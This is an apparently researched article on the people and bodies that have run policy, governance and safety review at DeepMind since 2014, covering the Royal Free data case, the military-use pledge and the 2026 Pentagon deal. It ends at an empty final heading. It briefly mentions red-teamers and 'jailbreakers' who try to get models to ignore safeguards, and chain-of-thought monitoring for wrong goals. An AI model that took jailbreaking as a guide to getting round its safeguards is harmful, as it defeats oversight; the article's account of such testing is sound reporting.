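# Who has led public policy, governance and global affairs at DeepMind since 2014

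## How DeepMind's policy and governance posts arose inside Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the artificial intelligence laboratory DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014. Suleyman and then Verity Harding led its policy work in the early years, followed by Nicklas Lundblad and Dorothy Chou. Most recently, Owen Larter, Tom Lue, Lila Ibrahim and Allan Dafoe have held the main policy and governance posts.

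### What the posts cover

Public policy work involves dealing with governments and legislators and forming the laboratory's views on laws. An example is preparing the response when the British government asked AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governance means the rules and bodies inside a company that determine what it may build and release, and who is responsible for it. One such body at Google DeepMind is the Responsibility and Safety Council, a committee that reviews research and models against Google's AI Principles, the company's published commitments on AI.

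The responsibility function consists of teams that review projects and models for harm before release. Before DeepMind published the protein structures predicted by its AlphaFold system in 2021, staff consulted more than 30 outside experts, partly to find out whether the release could help someone do damage. Frontier safety covers only severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models (frontier AI). Under the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind first issued in May 2024, staff test whether a model is approaching a "critical capability level", such as the ability to give serious help with a cyberattack. A model that reaches such a level needs stronger safeguards.

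Global affairs, the vaguest of the titles, usually belongs to an executive who oversees dealings with governments and the public, and often legal work. Tom Lue was DeepMind's vice-president of global affairs in January 2026, when defence contracts came up at a staff meeting. Lue said at the meeting that the company was "leaning more" into national security work, according to a Business Insider report relayed by TechSpot.

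Google also has its own government affairs organisation, under Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs. DeepMind's policy staff advise, publish and meet officials, but Walker's staff usually state Google's position on particular bills. This division limits what DeepMind's policy staff can promise, and it is easy to miss because Lue and Walker have nearly identical titles.

### The 2014 terms and the bid for independence

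DeepMind's founders tried to settle some questions of control by contract before they sold the company. Press reports at the time said that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. The second reported term was a bar on military use. Alex Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Hassabis describing it as a promise that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". The agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check how long the bar was meant to last, whether it bound the whole of Google, or what the founders could do if Google ignored it.

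Little is known about the ethics board either. DeepMind declined to say who sat on it. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes one meeting at the headquarters of Musk's company SpaceX, attended by Musk, Hassabis, Google's co-founder Larry Page, its then chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman. Musk left unimpressed. The board seems not to have met again in that form, and no decision by it is publicly known.

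The founders then spent years seeking a structure that would depend less on Google's goodwill. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the attempt had failed. According to a summary of the story in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), DeepMind's managers had proposed several options, including a partial spinout and a legal form of the kind non-profit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

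Hassabis drew a lesson from this that bears on every post described here. He told his biographer that he had at first wanted to secure safety in a "trustless" way, through rules that hold whoever is in charge. He later put his effort into building trust with Google's leaders, so that he would be included when safety questions came up. He also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing under real pressure. Turner, a former Google DeepMind research scientist, disputes this reasoning in a longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Turner argues that a person in Hassabis's position faces the same pressure as a board, with no transparency and with worse incentives: shares in the company, friendships with colleagues, and a self-image tied to the job. Turner also notes that Hassabis came to favour personal trust only after Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had refused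 the semi-independent board. Still, the 2014 ethics board is, if anything, evidence for Hassabis's doubts about boards.

### Mustafa Suleyman and DeepMind Health

Suleyman was the co-founder in charge of policy, ethics and health until 2019. He had earlier worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London, and at DeepMind he ran the applied side, which turned research into products. He also played a leading role in the Partnership on AI, an industry body, and in the research unit DeepMind Ethics and Society. He was therefore responsible both for winning hospitals as partners and for the checks on what DeepMind did with their data.

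In September 2015 DeepMind signed a data agreement with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a public body that runs hospitals in north London. The aim was an app called Streams, which would alert doctors when a patient's blood tests pointed to acute kidney injury, a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of kidney function. To build and test it, DeepMind received identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, including several years of history. DeepMind announced its health unit in February 2016, but the extent of the data became public only in April, when New Scientist published details of the agreement.

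The legal dispute was about consent. In British practice, a hospital can assume that patients agree to the sharing of their records for their own treatment, known as direct care, and the trust relied on that. But DeepMind had used the records to test an app before doctors were treating anyone with it, and most of the 1.6 million people had no kidney injury. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, who enforced Britain's data protection law, found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. It had not told patients enough about this use of their records, and they would not have expected it.

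Denham's finding was against the Royal Free, not DeepMind, because the hospital legally controlled the data and DeepMind processed it on the hospital's behalf. She imposed no fine, but the trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the arrangement, assess its effect on privacy and commission an outside audit. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams at the time was lawful. Suleyman and Dominic King, DeepMind's clinical lead, publicly accepted part of the blame, writing that they had underestimated the complexity of the health service and of the rules on patient data.

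By then DeepMind had set up an Independent Review Panel to oversee its health work. Julian Huppert, a former Liberal Democrat member of parliament, chaired it, and Richard Horton, editor of The Lancet, was among the members. They could question staff, read contracts and data agreements, commission outside reviews with money from DeepMind, and publish their findings, but they could not stop a project. In their first report, in July 2017, they criticised the vagueness of the original Royal Free agreement and DeepMind's failure to talk to patients and the public early on. A security review they had commissioned found only minor weaknesses. In their second report, in June 2018, they pressed DeepMind to explain its business model and its ties to Alphabet, and warned that it could gain too much market power over hospitals.

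Five months later DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google Health, a new division of the parent company. DeepMind closed the panel as part of the move, reasoning that a body set up for a British unit did not suit a global one. Critics recalled Suleyman's 2016 promise that patient data would never be connected to Google's accounts or products. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the records. That may well be true, but the panel was best placed to check it, and DeepMind could close the panel because it had created it. The panel, an outside board that had real access and published its findings, had lasted under three years. In December 2019 Suleyman announced that he was leaving DeepMind for a policy role at Google.

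### The military condition, from 2014 to the Pentagon agreement

The bar on military use looked secure for some years, and in 2018 the rest of Google adopted something similar. After thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google chose not to renew the contract. It then published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. In the same year DeepMind, its co-founders and Jeff Dean, a senior Google AI researcher, signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

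Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for AI leadership, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Defence work grew quickly afterwards. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google and other leading AI companies, and by December it had given all its personnel access to a platform that ran on Google's Gemini models. According to TechSpot, Hassabis told the January 2026 staff meeting that he was comfortable with Google's direction, and defended helping elected governments with work such as protection against cyberattacks and biological threats.

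Classified work went a step further because Google cannot see what its customer is doing. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, a rival developer, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Google signed a deal for classified work on April 27. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended its existing contract to give the Pentagon access to its models through a programming interface (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026).

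Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relays the deal's terms from The Information, which cited a person familiar with the matter. Under these reported terms, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

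Lawyers who read the wording thought the limits were nearly meaningless. In Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI pointed out that "should not", unlike "shall not", creates no enforceable duty. Bullock also read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. In an interview for Nolan's (2026) *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called the agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. The comparison is provisional because OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract.

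Walker handled the matter with staff. On the day of the signing, he supported the "consensus" on lawful use of AI in a note in an internal newsletter, without mentioning a deal. More than 600 employees had just signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. On the Tuesday, Walker answered the opposition in a memo, arguing that staying engaged with governments, including on national security, would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026) relayed that passage from the Financial Times. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the company still held that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight.

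Turner's account is the fullest from an insider, and it covers a point when DeepMind's policy staff might have influenced the outcome. Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms that would rule out autonomous targeting without human control but allow uses such as missile defence. Turner also proposed a seven-seat review body to advise on contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud division. No review could delay a deal by more than ten days, and a yearly report to AI staff would disclose any case in which executives had overruled the body.

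On April 1, 2026, Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior members of DeepMind's policy team evaluate it. Turner does not name them. One referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked the idea but warned that an answer would take months. Turner reminded the senior staff of the Pentagon's early July deadline for its contractors and offered to fly to London to answer questions. By his account, they never replied. Google signed before the end of April, and Turner left on June 9.

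The company's position, however, is that "nothing's changed about our principles", as Hassabis put it. He said this in an interview after the 2025 revision, so he was defending the new principles, not replying to Turner's resignation. According to Turner, the argument is that Google still considers whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, and that it needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. The claim of continuity has some merit, because the 2018 principles already included a test of benefits against risks. But they also listed things Google would not do whatever the test showed, and the revision removed that list.

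Turner replies that a principle is a commitment made in advance so that you cannot talk yourself out of it later. He adds that Google cannot weigh benefits against harms for uses it will never hear about. The second point is harder for Hassabis to answer, because it applies even if one accepts the weighing test and trusts the people who apply it.

Parts of Turner's case are weaker. He admits he is guessing when he infers from the lack of binding terms that Jeff Dean never threatened to resign, and he cannot know what Hassabis said to Pichai in private. He also concedes that Google dropped out of the bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so the internal checks do sometimes stop a project. The policy staff may have had reasons for their silence that he never learned. Still, nobody has publicly described what DeepMind's policy team did about the agreement, and according to Turner,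 no assessment was ready in time even though the laboratory's chief executive had requested one.

In May 2026 a group of London staff began campaigning for a union as another way to gain leverage. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service.

### The 2023 merger and the change of leadership in 2026

Two reorganisations have affected all these posts. In April 2023, under pressure from the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. The merger ended DeepMind's long attempt to gain more autonomy. Policy and responsibility staff who had worked for a research laboratory now belonged to the unit that builds Gemini, Google's main commercial model. The merger also made the 2014 condition harder to apply, because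 "technology coming out of DeepMind", once a fairly distinct category, now covered the models that Google sells widely, including to the Pentagon.

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. Google named no new chief executive. Pichai and Hassabis presented the change, in messages to staff that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, as a way to free Hassabis for the larger questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of a human. Pichai noted that Hassabis had already been spending much of his time on outside engagement, which in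 2026 included a proposal for a standards body.

Three engineers interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) were less sure. They said that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence without its own chief executive. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. Jeff Dean's departure to start a company became public the same day. Google told Axios that the two moves were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Turner, who welcomed Dean's exit, acknowledges that no public evidence ties it to the Pentagon agreement.

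Pichai listed Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities as Gemini development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Hassabis wrote that he would advise those leaders and work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters". Neither mentioned the policy, global affairs or responsibility teams, so it is unclear from their statements who now leads those staff.

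## The heads of public policy, from Verity Harding to Owen Larter

DeepMind seems to have had no separate head of policy until about 2016. Suleyman handled policy himself, and he spoke for DeepMind on cooperation between AI companies in eWeek's September 2016 report *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*. Verity Harding then arrived from Google. *Verity Harding*, a profile from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, where she now works, calls her the company's first global head of public policy.

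### Verity Harding, from about 2016 to 2021

Harding began in politics, as special adviser to Nick Clegg, then leader of the Liberal Democrats and Britain's deputy prime minister. In 2013 the committee that vets the jobs people take after leaving government approved her move to Google UK as public policy manager, subject to conditions (ACOBA, 2013). Most of her biographies omit that job and mention only her more senior one, as head of security policy for Google in Europe. There she dealt with online extremism and encryption, according to *Verity Harding*, a biography from the speaker agency WSB.

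The agency dates her time as DeepMind's global head of policy from 2016 to 2021. In October 2017, AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* described her as a former DeepMind policy manager who now co-led its new ethics unit. DeepMind's *AI for everyone*, a podcast episode from about 2019, still gave her title as co-lead. She may therefore have become "global head" only later in that period.

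Harding's end date is unclear because she left in stages. Jesus College, Cambridge's *Verity Harding* lists her as a researcher on secondment from DeepMind, where she had been global head of the Policy and Partnerships team. If DeepMind kept employing her after she gave up that post in 2021, eight years after joining Google, that would explain why the University of Cambridge credits her with a decade at Alphabet.

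Harding now directs the AI and Geopolitics Project at Cambridge and runs Formation Advisory, a consultancy she founded in 2022. Her book on AI and democracy came out in 2024.

As part of her work at DeepMind, she belonged to the expert network of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2018 and 2019. The network drafted the first AI principles agreed between governments, which the G20 group of large economies later adopted. Her biographies give most space to two organisations she helped to found, the Partnership on AI and DeepMind Ethics and Society, and they give different founding dates. Her University of Cambridge biography puts both in 2017, but the Partnership was announced on September 28, 2016, and the ethics unit on October 3, 2017.

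### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind set up the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, presented it as a forum where companies could openly discuss hard ethical questions and work out best practices on subjects including fairness, transparency, privacy and the reliability of AI systems. Fortune (2016) reported that each of the five large companies would have a seat on a ten-member board, and that the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments. It could therefore recommend good practice to its members but could not enforce it, and it had ruled out asking legislators to do so.

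The Bennett School and Harding's agency call her a co-founder of the Partnership, which is fair only in a loose sense. Suleyman signed DeepMind's announcement. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) named him and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-chairs and listed four other leaders, among them Francesca Rossi of IBM and Ralf Herbrich of Amazon. Harding was not among these senior researchers who fronted the project, though she may well have done much of the organising behind the scenes. She later served as the Partnership's treasurer, and from 2018 she co-chaired its working group on fair, transparent and accountable AI with Ed Felten, a former White House technology official.

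The Partnership continued after she left DeepMind, but the digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020, arguing that civil society's role was shrinking and that membership had not changed how the companies behaved. Access Now also disagreed with the Partnership's approach to ethics and risk, and wanted outright bans on some technologies, such as facial recognition used for mass surveillance. Its criticism is plausible given how the founders designed the body, but it is one member's judgement, and the Partnership still had 126 partner organisations in 2024.

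The founding companies and Apple first funded the Partnership on AI through multi-year grants. It has since found other backers, including a group of philanthropic funders that gave it $500,000 in May 2026 (Partnership on AI, 2026). Google DeepMind remains involved, now through its responsibility function. Helen King, its vice-president of responsibility, joined the partnership's board in August 2025.

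### DeepMind Ethics and Society

Harding was a founder of DeepMind Ethics and Society, an internal research unit. She led it with Sean Legassick, a technology consultant who had been a policy adviser to the company. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote that the unit aimed to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI. Their premise was that every application of AI should stay under "meaningful human control". The unit would carry out and fund research with people from the humanities, social sciences and civil society, and a group of independent Fellows would advise it.

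DeepMind's AI ethics unit launched with eight people, and DeepMind planned to triple that within a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). The headline tied the launch to the Royal Free dispute, on which the Information Commissioner had ruled three months before. That link is possible but hard to prove. AI Business reported that the unit had been in development for 18 months, which means work on it began around April 2016, well before the ruling but in the same month that the extent of the data agreement became public.

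The unit was also not the ethics board that Google had reportedly promised in 2014, as Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) noted, citing The Guardian. Harding and Legassick ran a research group with named leaders and published aims but claimed no power over DeepMind's projects. The Fellows could advise, but unlike the Independent Review Panel for health, they had no announced right to inspect contracts or question staff.

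DeepMind appears to have absorbed Ethics and Society into its Policy and Partnerships team without announcing the unit's closure. The best clue is Harding's Jesus College profile, which says she founded Policy and Partnerships as a "research and engagement unit" to explore the real-world impacts of AI, so that it works for the benefit of all. She and Legassick had launched Ethics and Society in almost the same words. If the unit did become part of Policy and Partnerships, Harding's team handled both ethics research and dealings with governments. The Bennett School now credits her with co-founding DeepMind's policy, ethics and "socio-technical" teams, the last of which study how AI systems and society affect each other. Some of the research therefore probably continued under other names.

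### Jennifer Bernal and Nicklas Lundblad

Jennifer Bernal was acting head of the Policy and Partnerships team. OECD's *Jennifer Bernal* gives her that title without a date, but Harding's team had the same name, so Bernal most likely served between Harding's departure from the post in 2021 and Lundblad's arrival. Bernal had also come from Google, where she managed policy strategy on media and intellectual property for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and she had held policy jobs in California and Washington. At DeepMind she worked with governments and policy specialists on how to govern new technologies. Internally, she was responsible for ensuring that DeepMind's research took account of the public's interest in safe and ethical AI.

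Nicklas Lundblad was a more senior recruit, with over twenty years in technology policy. He holds a doctorate in informatics and had been a vice-president of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce. At Google he became vice-president of public policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and then head of global policy planning. He then ran global technology policy at Stripe, a payments company, before DeepMind hired him.

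Impact CEE's speaker profile of Nicklas Lundblad for a 2023 conference lists him as Google DeepMind's director of public policy, responsible for its strategy and its engagement with governments. His OECD biography gives a broader title, head of global policy and public affairs. The biography is undated, so this could be a promotion or another name for the same job. He also sat on two OECD expert groups, one on AI risk and accountability and the other on AI futures.

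The largest known piece of policy work from that year is Google DeepMind's submission to the British government before the Bletchley Park summit. The government had suggested nine areas for the companies to cover, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the files that hold what a model has learned) from theft, sharing information with governments, and marking AI-generated material so that people can recognise it. Google DeepMind addressed each area in turn, and its response appeared in late October 2023 alongside those of several competitors.

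The hardest of the nine was "responsible capability scaling", which meant deciding in advance what a company would do if a model became dangerous. Google DeepMind could describe its review committees and tests, but it did not publish thresholds at which its safeguards would have to change until the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The submission was therefore mostly an account of existing practice, and the government had no legal power to hold the company to it. Safety and responsibility staff must have supplied much of the content, but coordinating an answer to a government is typically a job for a director of public policy.

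Lundblad has since left. Biteback Publishing's author biography, *Nicklas Berild Lundblad*, lists head of global policy at DeepMind among his past posts but doesn't include a leaving date. His successor, Owen Larter, was in post by February 2026, so Lundblad must have left the job between 2023 and then.

### Dorothy Chou and the two policy titles of 2023 and 2024

A second person appears to have led policy for part of that period. According to The AI Summit London's *Dorothy Chou*, in circulation by April 2024, Chou "leads Policy & Public Engagement" at Google DeepMind. Read alone, this would make her Lundblad's successor, or at least his equal.

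Her other titles suggest a narrower role. She was head of public affairs in 2023, according to *Dorothy Chou*, a conference biography, and later became director of public engagement. Both jobs concern the public and outside institutions more than legislation, and none of her biographies mentions a negotiation with a government or a position on a bill. Lundblad's OECD title covered "Global Policy and Public Affairs", which suggests that at some stage he was responsible for her field as well as his own. A third policy title was in use by June 2024, when Jennifer Beroshi was head of policy strategy and development, according to Analysys Mason's *Google DeepMind's vision* (2024).

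The most likely reading is that Lundblad handled relations with governments and Chou handled relations with everybody else, and that "policy" in Chou's 2024 title described a department they shared. The evidence for this is stronger for 2023, when both have a dated title, than for 2024, when only Chou does. Chou could have covered part of Lundblad's work for a time.

She had spent seven years at Google, where she created the company's first Transparency Report, which showed how laws and corporate policies affect free expression and privacy online. Nearly 90 companies now publish similar reports. She then led corporate communications at Dropbox and developed policy at Uber on consumer protection, safety and self-driving cars. At Uber she also started a campaign with civil rights activists to help people with minor offences on their records find work. As a result, about 7,000 people who had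 been unable to drive for Uber joined the company.

Chou went on to lead Google DeepMind's Public Engagement Lab, where she worked on what futures with AI could look like, according to SXSW London's *Dorothy Chou*. The festival first took place in June 2025, so she probably still had the job around then. She has since stepped back to become a strategic adviser, and has joined the team at UCLPartners, a London health partnership. UCLPartners' *Dorothy Chou* lists her earlier work as including strategy and partnerships in health, science and public institutions, and a key part in the AI for Science Fund. She also advises senior leaders on research ethics. None of this is lobbying in the usual sense, and public engagement and lobbying had clearly separated by the time Larter was appointed.

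### Owen Larter and the agreements with governments

Owen Larter spent 11 years at Microsoft, working in Britain and the United States and in global roles. By the end he was building a team for frontier AI policy in the company's Office of Responsible AI, which sets Microsoft's internal rules for AI systems. The Ditchley Foundation's *Mr Owen Larter* gives his full present title at DeepMind: senior director and head of frontier policy and public affairs. Other organisations shorten the title. Lawfare's *Owen Larter*, for example, omits "frontier", but there is no sign that it refers to a different post.

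Owen Larter's biographers do not say when he moved from Microsoft to Google DeepMind. The earliest firm date for him there is February 2026, when he gave a press interview at the India AI Impact Summit. He works under Tom Lue, whose teams cover legal affairs, public policy and frontier safety.

The Ditchley Foundation describes Larter's job as partly to shape regulation in the United States, Britain, the European Union and elsewhere. This includes technical standards, the detailed specifications that companies can use to show they comply with a law such as the EU's AI Act. Larter discussed these standards with Allen in *A Crash Course on AI Standards with Google DeepMind's Owen Larter*. He also sits on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, through which the leading AI companies develop common methods for testing models and reducing risks.

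The other half is National Partnerships for AI, a programme in which Google DeepMind partners with governments. It is meant to speed up the use of AI in public services and important industries, and to help countries prepare for much more powerful systems.

The British agreement is the fullest example. It is a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what both parties intend to do. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Hassabis signed it, according to the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind said it would open its first automated research laboratory in Britain in 2026 and work on new materials and clean energy, including nuclear fusion. British scientists would get access to its scientific AI models. The two sides also raised a possible version of Gemini for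 civil servants, which ministers hoped would cut routine paperwork, according to Computer Weekly's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to deliver AI*.

DSIT (2025), the British technology ministry, stated in its notes to the press that the memorandum was voluntary, not legally binding, free of financial commitments and without prejudice to later procurement decisions. The last point matters because a supplier that helps a government plan its use of AI has an interest in what the government then buys. Ministers remain free to choose another company, but Google could still gain an advantage through familiarity.

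The safety part has more substance. A separate research agreement with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, provides for sharing data and ideas and publishing jointly. The first topics are AI's effect on the economy and the monitoring of "chains of thought", the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, for signs that it is pursuing the wrong goals. AISI noted in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* that the two had already worked together for two years, including on tests of frontier models. This kind of agreement is useful to a policy team because officials who have studied a model closely are better placed to regulate it, though they need the company's consent to keep studying it.

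The Indian partnership, which Google DeepMind announced during the February 2026 summit, had more modest terms. Infinity Compliance's *Owen Larter of Google DeepMind*, a repost of the interview he gave that week, lists two. The company would work with the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, a public research funder, to make the company's own scientific models easier to obtain. It would also give $50,000 to the technology institute IIT-Bombay, which would use Gemma, Google's family of openly downloadable models, to build a database from health policy documents in Indian languages. That is a very small sum for a company of Google's size. India benefits mainly from access to the models, while Google gains many new users and a closer relationship with the government.

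Larter's team asks governments to adopt Google DeepMind's technology while advising them on how to regulate it. The two tasks can support each other, because officials learn what the models can do by using them. They can also conflict if a government comes to rely on Gemini and grows reluctant to restrict it. Harding's Ethics and Society unit worked on research and public debate, and had no national adoption programme.

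The security work has changed even more. In August 2026, Hackajob's *UK and Europe National Security Lead, DeepMind* (2026) advertised maternity cover for a post in the Policy and Partnerships team, which has kept or revived the name it had under Harding. The postholder would be Google DeepMind's main contact for defence, intelligence and national security bodies in Britain, France, Germany and NATO, and would represent its expertise on cyberattacks and biological threats. Much of this work is protective, and the advertisement does not mention supplying weapons technology. Still, a permanent role for dealing with such bodies is a large change for a laboratory that had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of its sale.

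Larter still held his post on June 2, 2026, when he and Frazier discussed national partnerships and policymaking inside AI companies in the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Larter, 2026). It is less certain that he has kept it through the reorganisation that began in August. The job advertisement appeared three days after Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and still placed the policy team within Google DeepMind. On August 28, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google would transfer the responsibility team, about 90 people, to its own global affairs organisation in early September. The transfer would bring those staff closer to Google's lobbyists, but the report does not establish that Larter's team moved with them or that anyone has replaced him.

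## The executives for governance, responsibility and frontier safety

Tom Lue runs the department that includes Owen Larter's policy team. The department appears to come under Lila Ibrahim, who was chief operating officer until early 2026 and is now chief AI readiness officer. Helen King and Allan Dafoe also matter for safety decisions. King leads the responsibility function, and Dafoe's team works on the governance of the most advanced models. None of these executives seems able to approve a release alone. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a committee called the Launch Review forum approves Google DeepMind's model releases.

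### Lila Ibrahim

Ibrahim started as a microprocessor designer at Intel and became chief of staff to its chief executive, Craig Barrett. She later worked for the investor John Doerr at Kleiner Perkins, then became chief operating officer of Coursera, an online education company. DeepMind hired her as its first chief operating officer, to work with Hassabis on the laboratory's next phase of growth. Royle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana* that she took up the post in 2018 after more than 50 hours of interviews and with no formal background in AI.

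Ibrahim's job went well beyond operations. World Economic Forum's *Lila Ibrahim* lists governance and ethics, policy and communications among her duties, along with chairing DeepMind's responsibility initiatives. Milken Institute's *Lila Ibrahim*, a 2025 biography, also includes legal affairs and government relations. She therefore oversaw both the people who represented the laboratory to governments and the people who checked its research for harm. The reviewers could take their concerns to a senior executive, but she was also responsible for the growth that their reviews might slow.

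Ibrahim's title changed to chief AI readiness officer in early 2026. Royle, writing in Fortune on August 12, dated the change to "earlier this year", and Stackforce's *Lila Ibrahim*, a profile on a career-data site, gives January. Team4Tech's *Lila Ibrahim*, from the education charity she co-founded, confirms the title and describes the job as preparing the world for more capable AI, with teams that work across industry, education, government and civil society.

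Only Stackforce lists those teams: Frontier AI Global Affairs (Lue's department), the Public Engagement Lab, an "Impact Accelerator" and the responsibility team. The wording reads like Ibrahim's own career summary, but Stackforce is an aggregator, which makes it weak evidence for who reports to whom. If the list is right, she gave up running the laboratory's operations and kept most of her policy and review work. She may since have lost the responsibility team too, because Google planned to move it out of DeepMind in September.

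### Tom Lue

Before joining DeepMind, Lue clerked for Justice Sonia Sotomayor at the US Supreme Court and advised on national security and emerging technology at the Justice Department. He was then deputy and acting general counsel of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending and reviews regulations. After a period at Google, he became deputy general counsel of Waymo, the self-driving car company. He handled regulatory, product, litigation and employment matters there, according to the American Law Institute's *Thomas S. Lue*.

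Tom Lue became general counsel at DeepMind and was also head of governance by December 2023, when Robertson interviewed him for *5 questions for Google DeepMind's Tom Lue* (2023). By September 2025 his title had changed to vice-president of frontier AI global affairs, according to his interview in Mayer Brown's *Leadership in the Law*.

The new post covers the legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams, according to Stanford University's *Tom Lue*. Since Lue already oversaw law and governance, the main addition was probably public policy. The combination makes practical sense because the lawyers who interpret the EU's AI Act, the policy staff who discuss it with officials and the specialists who work on DeepMind's own safety rules all answer to one person. The people who help write the company's safety commitments also share a boss with the people who have to defend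 those commitments to legislators.

### Helen King and the route to a release

King was vice-president of responsibility in February 2026, when she and Richardson introduced Google's yearly account of its safeguards in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). Much of her team's work is testing. Dawn Bloxwich, who works on responsible development and innovation, described it in a podcast episode with Lue, which Poddtoppen lists as *How DeepMind redteams AI and why it matters*. Staff combine structured tests with attacks by subject experts and "jailbreakers", people who try to get a model to ignore its safeguards.

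Ibrahim, as chief operating officer, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council with King. The council reviewed the first Gemini models, which Google released in December 2023. The developers began with an impact assessment, which set out the benefits and harms they expected. Council members from several disciplines commented on the assessment and on the planned policies, tests and safeguards, and set targets for the tests in areas such as child safety.

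Staff outside the development team then ran separate "assurance" tests to inform the release decision. They told the developers the general findings but withheld the test questions so nobody could train a model to pass.

The council's power to stop projects is less clear. Google has described its role as evaluating projects and advising the teams behind them, and there is no publicly known case of it blocking a model. According to the *Progress Report*, the Launch Review forum has the power to approve models, while products built on them go through other reviews. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, sits above these reviews and advises on long-term risks and opportunities.

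Google's description of these forums leaves out the Responsibility and Safety Council. The council may now advise at an earlier stage, or the Launch Review forum may have taken over its work on models. The description also omits who sits on that forum and how its members settle disagreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether King or anyone else from her function has a vote.

The responsibility team's move to Google's global affairs organisation makes this more important. Darth Sahara (2026), citing Quartz in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reported that the team tests models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. Several members worried that the move would limit their independence and their access to DeepMind's developers. DIGITIMES reported that some also feared they would be less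 able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

King replied that the team would continue the same work and keep its headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind. She added that Google would continue to support outside publication of its research. Google said it was uniting its safety and responsibility teams to give them more influence over models and products.

Moving reviewers out of the laboratory whose models they review has some merit, because they would no longer answer to executives under pressure to release the next Gemini. But the lobbyists they would join have their own reasons to dislike an embarrassing finding. King's assurances cover resources and access, but not who can overrule the team.

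### Allan Dafoe

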